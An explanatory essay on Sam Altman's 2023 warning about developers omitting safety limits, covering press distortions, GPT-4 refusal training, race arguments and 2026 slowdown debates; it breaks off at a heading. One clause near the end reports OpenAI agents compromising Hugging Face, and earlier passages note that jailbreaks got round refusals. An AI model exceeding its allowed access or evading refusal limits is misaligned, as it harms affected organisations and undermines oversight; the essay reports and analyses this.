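# Sam Altman's 2023 warning that other AI developers would leave out OpenAI's safety limits

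## What did Altman say, and what question was he answering?

In a filmed interview with ABC News on 15 March 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, spent about sixteen seconds warning about other AI developers. He said that OpenAI would not be the only company to create this technology, and that "other people" would not "put some of the safety limits that we put on it." He thought society had "a limited amount of time to figure out how to react to that" and how to regulate and handle it.

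OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Altman writes in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the founders announced it in December 2015. O’Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, says it became a business shortly after 2018. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, came out in late 2022 and had 100 million monthly users within a few months. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, to paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*.

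Rebecca Jarvis, ABC's chief business, technology and economics correspondent, interviewed Altman the next day. She also questioned Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who ran its research, product and safety teams. The network published a written article on 16 March, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), and a 21-minute video dated 17 March, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023). Brigham Young University hosts a machine-generated transcript of the video, which misspells ChatGPT as "ChatGBT" and doesn't mark who is speaking. ABC's article attributes the warning to Altman, but readers have to infer who said some of the other lines.

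### The bomb question

Twelve minutes into the video, Altman is talking about jobs. He says he worries most about speed, because large shifts in work could come within a few years. Jarvis then changes the subject and asks, "Could it tell me how to build a bomb?"

Altman answers that it shouldn't, and starts a comparison with Google search. The transcript is garbled here, perhaps because Jarvis interrupted, but the phrase "we put constraints" is clear. Altman says he doesn't think OpenAI's version would give the instructions, and that Google already does, so the technology wouldn't reveal anything new. One or two of these lines could be Jarvis's. Still, Altman says that "every incremental degree" by which someone makes the information easier to get is "something to avoid". He gives the warning immediately afterward, without being asked a new question.

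Altman's warning came at the end of an answer about bomb-making, and his earlier remarks in that answer explain why he would worry. By his account, OpenAI's constraint only avoids making the information easier to find and doesn't keep it from anyone. The constraint achieves very little if another company's model explains bomb-making as readily as GPT-4 could, because a determined user will use that model instead. Altman didn't spell out this reasoning, but it is the natural way to connect his remark about Google to his remark about other developers.

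"Safety limits" here means limits on what a model will tell a user. When a model declines a request that its developer judges harmful, this is usually called refusal. Earlier in the video someone, probably Murati, uses the same example, saying that GPT-4 is "much less likely" than previous systems to help with a bomb. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied the launch, also uses the bomb example. When asked "How can I create a bomb?", an early version of GPT-4 began to set out steps and considerations, starting with the bomb's purpose and target, but a later version declined.

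OpenAI produced the later version by training the early one further. Human raters judged the model's answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. That left it unreliable on harmful requests and sometimes too cautious with harmless ones, so OpenAI added an automatic grader. The grader was GPT-4 itself, which used a written rubric to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing a set of harmful requests and answering a set of harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It also acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the limits, still worked.

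Early GPT-4 would discuss the bomb, and OpenAI had to train it not to. The extra training seems to have added little to the model's general ability, since the version without human feedback did about as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version with it. A developer who skipped the refusal training would therefore still have a capable model, and would have saved some work. Exams are a narrow test, and the finished GPT-4 was better than the raw model in other ways, such as avoiding common falsehoods. But leaving out the limits takes no special skill, so Altman's prediction is easy to believe.

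Altman's wording is loose enough that very little would make the prediction literally true. He said "some of" the safety limits, so a developer who kept most of them and dropped a few would fit. He said "other people" and named no company or country. (Google comes up in the exchange only as a search engine.) He gave no date, and "a limited amount of time" could mean months or decades. Developers also have to decide which requests their models should refuse, and a rival could leave out one of OpenAI's limits just by deciding differently. OpenAI itself removed some refusals between the early and later versions of GPT-4. For example, the later version answered a question about where to buy cheap cigarettes that the early version had refused. The prediction could therefore be literally true without anything dangerous having happened.

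The danger Altman described in 2023 required a person who wanted something harmful and a model that would supply it, not a machine acting on its own. Jarvis had raised that possibility separately, nearly four minutes earlier, when she asked whether the model could take the place of the human who is able to switch it off. Altman replied that this happens in science-fiction films, but that the real model was sitting on a server and "waits until someone gives it an input." He said much the same in September 2025, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that such systems "don't do anything unless you ask", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025).

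### What he wanted done

After the warning, Jarvis asked how OpenAI decides what goes into its models. Altman pointed to policy and safety teams. He said the company had finished GPT-4 about seven months earlier and had since spent its time with outside experts, auditors and "red teamers", who attack a system to find its faults. Asked who should define the guardrails for society, he said, "Society should."

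Altman suggested, as one possibility among many, that representatives of the major governments and of trusted international institutions write a governing document. It would set out what an AI system should do, what it shouldn't do, and some very dangerous things it must never touch. Developers "like us" would then work from it. But the developers he had warned about less than two minutes earlier are the ones least likely to follow such a document by choice, and he doesn't say in the published video who would make them follow it.

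For the present, he made a more modest request that governments "come up to speed quickly" and get insight into what the leading developers were doing and how capable their systems were. OpenAI had made a similar request in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. It also called for independent audits before release and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

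Gradual release was the part of his position that OpenAI could carry out alone. Under this policy, which the company calls "iterative deployment," it puts successive models before the public so that faults show while the stakes are low. Altman argued that if OpenAI worked in secret, got as far as a "GPT-7" and then released it all at once, the downside would be much greater, because people need time to find out what goes wrong and what helps. He also argued that products in public use get governments' attention, and that good policy takes a while to make. Gradual release is in effect his answer to the limited time in the warning, since society can't prepare for something it has never seen.

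The February essay included a condition that did not come up in the published interview: OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". Altman has since become surer of the policy. In December 2025 he called it "one of our best decisions ever", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes OpenAI's plans for making society more resilient to AI as an expansion of it.

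Jarvis asked Altman twice why he was building the technology at all. The first time, about seven minutes in, he answered with its benefits: a personal tutor in every pocket, better medical advice than anyone can get now, creative tools, and, for every profession, the kind of assistant programmers already had. The second time, she first listed the harms, from lost jobs to machines smarter than all of humanity, and ended with "Why Sam?" He replied that AI could also do the opposite of all those things. He didn't say either time that others would build it anyway, which is the central claim of what became known as the race argument. He brought up less careful developers in this interview as a problem for society to prepare for, but never gave them as his reason for building AI.

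The second of those exchanges turned into a thought experiment. Three questions run together in the transcript, each about pushing a button to stop AI. The first two ask whether you would push it if that meant giving up the cure for all diseases, or a very good education for every child. Altman seems to be turning the question back on Jarvis here. The third seems to be her reply, asking whether he would push it if there were a 5% chance that AI would end the world. "I would push a button to slow it down," Altman said, and added that people would need to find ways to slow the technology over time.

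That is a substantial statement from the head of the leading AI company, though he didn't explain how the slowing would work. He neither accepted the 5% as an estimate nor disputed it. The idea came up again in June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed".

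### The warning in ABC's article

The written ABC News article, unlike the video, includes the warning twice, and only the second appearance follows the question about bombs. After describing Altman's worries about disinformation and cyberattacks, the article discusses the fear of machines that plot world domination. Altman doesn't share that fear, because the model waits for an input and is "very much in human control". But the article says he does worry about which humans might be in control, and it gives the warning as his explanation, including the sentence about society's limited time. The bomb question comes much further down, under the heading "Precautions against bad actors", and the warning follows it. This second version adds the lead-in about OpenAI not being the only creator and omits the sentence about society.

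The warning appears once in the published video, after the bomb question. At the point in the video that matches the article's first passage, Altman says that the model waits for an input, and Jarvis observes that the humans in control of it have a huge amount of power. The reply, almost certainly Altman's, is "We do worry a lot about authoritarian governments developing this." Jarvis then quotes Vladimir Putin on the race for AI. The article also goes on to Putin here, but it has the warning in place of the sentence about authoritarian governments.

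Putting the quote after a different question changes its meaning. After a question about who controls AI, "other people" sounds like dictators and "safety limits" sounds like checks on their power. But when the quote follows a question about bombs, it describes a rival company whose chatbot answers questions that ChatGPT won't. Altman had both worries, but he expressed them about three and a half minutes apart and in different words.

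Altman may have given the warning twice, with only one instance surviving the edit. ABC's writers had more footage than the long video contains, since they quote lines that are absent from it, including the one about human control. The network also cut the material in more than one way. ABC News' *Inside the mind behind ChatGPT* (2023) runs eight and a half minutes, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) runs about four and a half.

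But the two printed versions of the key sentence differ only by a final "it", and people seldom repeat such a long sentence so exactly. The article isn't a strict transcript anyway, since it has Altman saying that OpenAI must be "careful" where the video's transcript has "cautious". Joined together, with the shared sentence counted once, the two printed quotations match the answer in the video almost word for word. More likely, someone at ABC split one answer between two parts of the article and used its middle sentence in both, though only the unedited footage could settle the question.

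## How did the press change the warning, and how was it received?

Several of the outlets that repeated Altman's warning seem to have copied it from ABC's written article without checking the video. ABC News printed an ellipsis after "A thing that I do worry about is", where BYU's transcript has no gap, and the magazine Fortune and the technology news site Futurism printed the same ellipsis. The article presents the warning in two different contexts, so a reporter working from it could form quite different ideas of who the "other people" were.

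### Who the "other people" became

In Fortune's 18 March story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*, Mollman (2023) took the "other people" to be OpenAI's competitors. The recording supports this reading, because Altman had just said that OpenAI wouldn't be the only "creator" of the technology. Mollman also rejoined the two parts of the quotation that ABC had separated, so he gave readers the whole warning, but he left out the question that led to it.

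The reporter added that Altman had suggested some rivals might be "far less concerned" than OpenAI about guardrails. Altman had only talked about what other developers would leave out, not about how much they cared. The headline went further, dropping Altman's "some of" and changing the prediction to say that other developers "won't put on safety limits". A rival whose chatbot refused to explain bomb-making would contradict the headline, but could still fit what Altman said.

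Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI CEO Warns That Competitors Will Make AI That's More Evil*, published by Futurism, linked to Fortune's story and kept its reference to competitors. Nobody says "evil" in the interview; Futurism added the word, and the "more" is a dig at OpenAI. TweakTown's later *ChatGPT creator warns of competing AI systems that will be dangerous*, which credits Futurism, treats the competitors' systems as certain to be dangerous and gives Altman a motive for his warning. Harrison Dupré had remarked that OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 partly to keep its workings from the kind of bad actors Altman described. According to TweakTown, OpenAI fears that someone will copy GPT-4 without its limits, "hence the warnings from Altman". Altman didn't mention the secrecy about GPT-4 anywhere in the published interview.

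The Washington Examiner's *Good for public to be ‘little scared’ of ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO says* introduces the quotation as a warning about people with "less than honorable interests" getting their hands on the technology. That sounds like malicious users, whereas Altman's "other people" were AI developers. The article then turns to Russia, as ABC's article turns to Putin. The Examiner also attributed the cyberattacks Altman feared to "foreign entities", a detail he hadn't given, and dated the Wednesday interview to a Sunday.

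NBC Boston left out the warning and reported only the separate remark about authoritarian governments. It said overseas governments were already bringing competing AI to market, citing Ernie bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

On 8 June, Fortune published *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023), a list of 15 Altman quotations that put the two remarks under the heading "Axis of evil", George W. Bush's phrase for Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The entry runs the line about authoritarian governments straight into the warning about safety limits, as if Altman had said them together. In March Fortune had described the careless people as OpenAI's competitors, and by June it was listing them with hostile states. The list also places the "little bit scared" line in a Senate hearing, though Altman said it to ABC.

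A second Futurism article, from late March, has the oddest version. A bracketed insertion adds a second "not", so Altman literally predicts that OpenAI will be the only creator of the technology. The article also credits one of his remarks to Fox News.

Some of these slips are trivial, but changing who is to blame matters because each culprit calls for a different remedy. Dealing with careless developers takes rules that bind every developer. A single company can do something about malicious users by monitoring who uses its models and how. Neither measure would do much about an authoritarian government building its own models.

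### Taking OpenAI's limits on trust

Harrison Dupré's article is fairer than its headline. She grants that Altman has a point "to some degree", because many companies and superpowers in an AI arms race are likely to put power and profit ahead of safety and ethics, and the technology is outpacing regulation. But she thinks AI is too unpredictable for anyone to know how its safeguards will work until the public has the product. Her example is Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, which allegedly tested its Bing chatbot in India, ran into serious problems, and released it in the United States anyway.

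Harrison Dupré mainly objects to OpenAI's secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The public therefore had to trust that OpenAI was auditing and regulating itself properly and that its profit motive would never conflict with humanity's interests. Altman was calling for regulation, but his company was still operating without it and deciding for itself what counted as safe. She calls this "a serious trust fall". She doesn't accuse OpenAI of being a bad actor, and she thinks much worse ones will almost certainly exist. She also thinks it is probably good that Altman voices his fears. But she advises taking the warning "with a grain of salt", since OpenAI was doing "much more telling than showing".

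This is a good criticism, because the warning compares OpenAI with everyone else and outsiders could see little of OpenAI's side. Harrison Dupré goes too far, though, in saying that OpenAI won't tell anyone the specifics of how its guardrails work, since the report outlines how the company trained GPT-4 to refuse requests. Refusals are also unusually easy to check, because any subscriber could ask about bombs and read the answer. But outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's figures for how much the training had helped, or how thorough its testing had been. In the report, OpenAI promised independent auditing and said it would show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific openness, though it could overrule their advice.

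On 15 March, the day ABC interviewed Altman, The Verge published an explanation of OpenAI's secrecy from Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him calling the competitive and safety reasons "self evident", though safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety would become the stronger reason as models grew powerful enough for someone to do great harm with them easily.

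OpenAI had at first promised to collaborate freely with other researchers. Sutskever now said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI, or publishing a model for others to use and alter, was unwise.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, regarded the secrecy as mainly commercial for the time being, which undercuts TweakTown's account of it. He described other developers as a danger to the business in the same week that Altman described them as a danger to the public. Both can be true, but keeping OpenAI's methods secret slows down careful competitors as much as careless ones, and makes OpenAI's claim to be careful harder to verify.

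The experts in Vincent's article mostly wanted more openness. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, understood the business case but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever conceded "merit" in the idea that wider study helps to develop safeguards, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason.

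Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but didn't want individual companies making such decisions. She wanted agreed practices, and a bigger role for independent third parties in judging whether a model should be released. Altman made a similar point to ABC when he said that society should define the guardrails.

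### Frankness or salesmanship?

Mollman found Altman "notably forthcoming" about the dangers, given that his company sells AI tools, and thought that OpenAI's origins as a safety-minded nonprofit might explain it. He also pointed to tweets from February in which Altman said that regulation would be critical and that institutions would need time. Altman was therefore already making much the same argument before GPT-4 came out, which is some evidence that he didn't think it up for the launch.

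The news site Tech Policy Press discussed the interview in an April podcast that opens with a clip of the "little bit scared" exchange. In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Hendrix (2023) counts himself among the sceptics but also makes the case for OpenAI. He says the company had perhaps been more open about the potential harms of its technology than any other start-up, and had published research on disinformation and on jobs, whereas social media executives took some two decades and "lots of Congressional subpoenas" to start explaining the potential harms of their own. He asks whether this openness wasn't what people wanted from technology firms.

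His guest, the columnist Brian Merchant, agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit. He then asked why its most apocalyptic claims were coming just as it stood to make the most money and was closing off its research.

Merchant had set out the sceptical case on 31 March in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that fear sells AI in two ways. It makes people curious to try a product that might remake the world, and it makes companies worry about being left behind if their competitors adopt AI first. He thought the second mattered more because he expected most of OpenAI's income to come from business customers. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

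He also pointed to OpenAI's conduct, writing that if you really believed your product was that dangerous, you wouldn't "slap it onto a search engine" that billions of people can use. He knew Altman's argument for gradual release, but thought it amounted to asking the public to trust Altman and his "newly cloistered company" as it chased a projected $1 billion in revenue the following year.

Merchant's column addressed Altman's "little bit scared" remark and Sutskever's comments to The Verge, and its argument doesn't fully apply to the warning about safety limits. General fear of AI helps sell every company's AI, including Google's, whereas a warning that other developers will be less careful could help only OpenAI. Merchant came closer to this second point on the podcast, where he said that OpenAI was presenting itself as "the safe stewards in the Citadel", the only ones who could build the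 technology and the ones who would profit most from it. He also said he didn't know whether the strategy was fully conscious.

The wording of the warning doesn't show whether Altman was sincere or calculating, since he could have said the same thing either way. Some of its promotional effect also came from the headlines, where "won't put on safety limits" and "will be dangerous" made a much starker contrast with OpenAI than anything Altman said.

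A related suspicion is that talk of careless developers helps OpenAI shape regulation in its favour. Rules modelled on OpenAI's existing limits would be easy for it to follow and might be hard for its rivals. Merchant told Hendrix that OpenAI's reputation let it "command and steer the conversation", but neither his column nor Harrison Dupré's article includes an accusation that Altman was seeking favourable rules. The interview only weakly supports the idea, since the scrutiny Altman asked for would have covered OpenAI too.

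None of this coverage includes a reply from a rival developer. The closest thing to a reply came on 22 May, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times that AI was "too important not to regulate". On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for governments to work together on the risks of superintelligence, Fortune (2023) reported. Pichai was making a general case for regulation, but he didn't seem worried that new rules would hold Google back, if that was what Altman hoped.

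Doubts about Altman's candour have lasted. In April 2026, soon after The New Yorker published an investigation of his time as chief executive, he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* said that he "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side".

### The letter calling for a pause

A week after the ABC interview, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers. The letter didn't mention Altman's warning, but it dealt with the same problem of competition. Altman saw the danger in other developers, whereas the letter described AI labs in general as locked in an "out-of-control race", without exempting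 OpenAI.

The letter also quoted OpenAI's February essay, which had suggested that outside review and limits on computing power might be needed at some point. The letter agreed and stated that "that point is now."

If one lab paused alone, the others could carry on without it, so the letter called for a public and verifiable pause that would "include all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them. These protocols would have given careless developers a minimum standard to meet, much like the governing document that Altman had described to Jarvis.

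But the pause would have missed many of the developers Altman was worried about. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed how few developers it addressed. A company with a weaker model that refused nothing could have carried on as before, and in March 2023 OpenAI's rivals were still trying to catch up with GPT-4.

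Altman responded on 13 April by video at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event. He agreed with parts of the letter's argument, according to Business Insider, and pointed, as he had with ABC, to the months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he complained the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said OpenAI wasn't training a successor to GPT-4. He defended OpenAI's own caution but did not address the letter's harder question of whether all the leading developers could agree to stop together.

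On 30 May, Altman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance than the letter he had criticised. It contained no request for any developer to stop doing anything.

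## Does the prospect of careless rivals justify building the technology?

People who build AI while warning about it often defend themselves by pointing to somebody worse. Written out in full, the race argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Some of those builders will be less careful than we are.
3. A careful builder at the front of the field lowers the total risk.
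4. So we should keep building.

Altman's 2023 warning supports the race argument's premise that some rivals will be careless. It mostly, but not fully, supports the premise that someone will build the technology anyway. He said that OpenAI wouldn't be the only creator, which means that others will build alongside OpenAI. The race argument requires that they would build just as much without OpenAI. The difference matters if other companies learn from the leader, and GPT-4 had just shown them what was possible.

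Altman's warning does not by itself justify OpenAI's building the technology, because nothing in the interview supports the claim that a careful builder lowers the total risk. Altman concluded instead that society had limited time to work out how to regulate it. Rules that bound every developer would weaken the case for building to stay ahead of careless rivals, since there would be fewer of them. Someone could still favor regulation and think OpenAI should build carefully until the rules arrive.

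### Where OpenAI reasoned from its rivals

Altman had come much closer to the full argument in a private email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit, and said the project would support all regulation. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI seven months later, and the email became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against it.

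Altman doesn't explain in the email what was wrong with Google. He may have expected it to be careless, or disliked the idea of one company owning the technology. The nonprofit would have addressed the concern about ownership, but it wouldn't by itself have made anyone's AI safer.

Two months after the ABC interview, OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons in *Governance of superintelligence* for building AI far more capable than people. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop it would be difficult and risky, because the cost of building it was falling and more developers were joining in. The second reason is a version of the claim that someone will build it anyway. The leaders didn't argue there that OpenAI's own care justified its taking part.

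In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision about rivals' conduct to its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which set out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. The framework covers only severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It most closely tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability creates a new one.

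If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to "adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area, which in practice means lowering them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, lists four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and the framework adds a commitment to share information to prove this.

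The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has made a dangerous capability available. In the ABC interview, Altman had drawn the opposite lesson from Google's search results, saying he wanted to avoid making bomb instructions even slightly easier to get. The two positions are compatible if even a small increase in risk counts as "meaningfully" increasing it. If only a large increase counts, several developers could each relax their safeguards a little because the others had, each adding little risk but together adding a great deal.

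The promise to stay more protective than the other developer is weaker than it sounds, because a very careless rival makes it easy to keep. A company could drop most of its filters on biological weapons and still be more protective than a rival with none. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

Rivals' conduct can also affect an ordinary release decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to this step, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

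Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems while admitting the risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

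OpenAI says in the clause itself that staying above the rival's level is supposed to prevent a "race to the bottom." Tegmark's statement was about the industry in general and didn't address the four conditions, which are real constraints if OpenAI keeps to them. But he and Marcus were right that competitors now had some influence over what OpenAI required of itself.

It isn't clear whether the clause about what happens when a rival releases something dangerous still stands in late 2026. OpenAI calls the framework "a living document". Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* that in September 2026 Altman described preparedness frameworks as an older tool, concerned mainly with the release of finished models. He said OpenAI had added checks before large training runs. Those checks fill a gap in the framework, but they don't repeal the clause.

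### When does a careful builder lower the risk?

A careful developer that joins a race might reduce the risk by winning in place of a less careful one, but it might also increase the risk by making everyone hurry.

Suppose a careless developer is already building and a careful one is deciding whether to join in. Let b be the risk of catastrophe if the careless developer builds alone. If the careful developer enters, let p be its chance of getting there first, and a the risk if it does. Let b′ be the risk if the careless developer gets there first anyway. Entry helps only if

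p·a + (1 − p)·b′ < b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careless developer's risk is 20% if the careful one stays out (b), and that the careful developer has a 0.6 chance of winning if it enters (p). If the careful developer's risk is 5% and the careless one's stays at 20%, the total is 3% + 8% = 11%, so entry nearly halves the risk. Now suppose that competition makes both cut corners, raising the careful developer's risk to 15% and the careless one's to 30%. The total is then 9% + 12% = 21%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out, even though it is half as risky as its rival and more likely to win.

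Rearranging the inequality separates the two effects:

p·(b − a) > (1 − p)·(b′ − b)

The left side is the benefit of a safer winner, and the right side is the harm from making the careless developer hurry. In the second example, the benefit is 3 percentage points and the harm is 4. Entry would help there only if the careful developer had more than a two-in-three chance of winning. That gives it a reason to seek a bigger lead, but seeking one is likely to make everybody hurry more.

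OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it released GPT-4, listing "racing dynamics" as a particular concern in the system card, the safety part of the model's technical report. It feared that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, and it called this "acceleration risk". It had recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect that risk. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce it, and so would a quieter publicity strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

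OpenAI said that acceleration risk was one reason it spent eight months on safety work before the launch. But it didn't report taking the further six months, and Altman was filming with a national television network the day after the release. The company did caution that quiet publicity has a limited effect when anyone can easily try a product's new abilities, and that its forecasting method was experimental. The system card doesn't quantify the acceleration risk, so readers can't use it to judge which of the invented examples is nearer the truth. It does show that OpenAI expected its own launch to affect its rivals' behavior, which the simple version of the race argument leaves out.

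The formula also assumes that the outcome depends on who builds the technology first. This might be right for superintelligence, if the first developer to build it could stop the others. It doesn't fit the danger Altman described to ABC, because a later chatbot could still explain bomb-making even if a careful developer had built one first.

If both systems end up in use and either could cause a catastrophe independently, the careful developer's risk adds to its rival's. With invented risks of 5% for the careful developer and 20% for the careless one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%, compared with 20% if the careful developer had stayed out. The careful developer could then reduce the overall risk only by making its rival safer. In this example, the rival's risk would have to fall from 20% to below about 16%.

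Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, argues that a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt safer practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The company publishes its safety methods and attracts staff with its good practices, and competitors copy them so as not to lose out. Amodei says that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

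That recollection comes from someone with a stake in the answer, but there is at least one public example. In September 2026 Amodei offered independent evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that an employee has. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman promised to match the offer within a day. Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback, since it works best for the leading company and being ahead "also accelerates the field".

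Every developer can also claim to be the careful one. Altman proposed what became OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, later started xAI. Each new company might well have been safer than the one before, but each also added a competitor. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026, he described the two companies as racing each other to superintelligence and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

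### Does China change the answer?

The best-known argument for racing in 2026 is about competition between countries. On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, contrasted his remarks with the fears of researchers inside the AI companies. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, largely agreed with Bessent.

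Bessent's argument resembles the race argument, but it distinguishes developers by nationality rather than by care. He claimed that losing to China would be intolerable, not that American companies would build more safely than Chinese ones. He also took for granted that China would refuse to pause. A government that wouldn't pause alone might still pause as part of a deal, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

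Amodei makes a stronger version of the case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) argued that declining to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. In November he added that carefully built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others built carelessly. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he also said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the United States would lose its lead if it stopped alone for more than about a year. But a country with a six-month lead can use some of that time for safety, so the risk of losing the lead is a reason not to stop for long, but doesn't justify going as fast as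 possible.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Bessent's argument does not resolve that last question, because building such an AI first is worth little to a country that then loses control of it.

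In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues against racing. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

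Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence (make it reliably do what people intend). He expects that to take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei cites the same short lead as a reason not to stop development.

In terms of the inequality, Lifland thinks the careful developer's own risk is high, so there is little to gain from its winning. Some people at the leading companies partly agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September, soon after OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said his company was trying its best but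 had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Lifland's plan is better reasoned than Bessent's position because it tests whether China would agree to slow down, with racing as the fallback. Its weakness is that a pause would start using up the American lead immediately, and negotiations over something this important could easily last longer than six to twelve months.

### OpenAI's turn towards pacing

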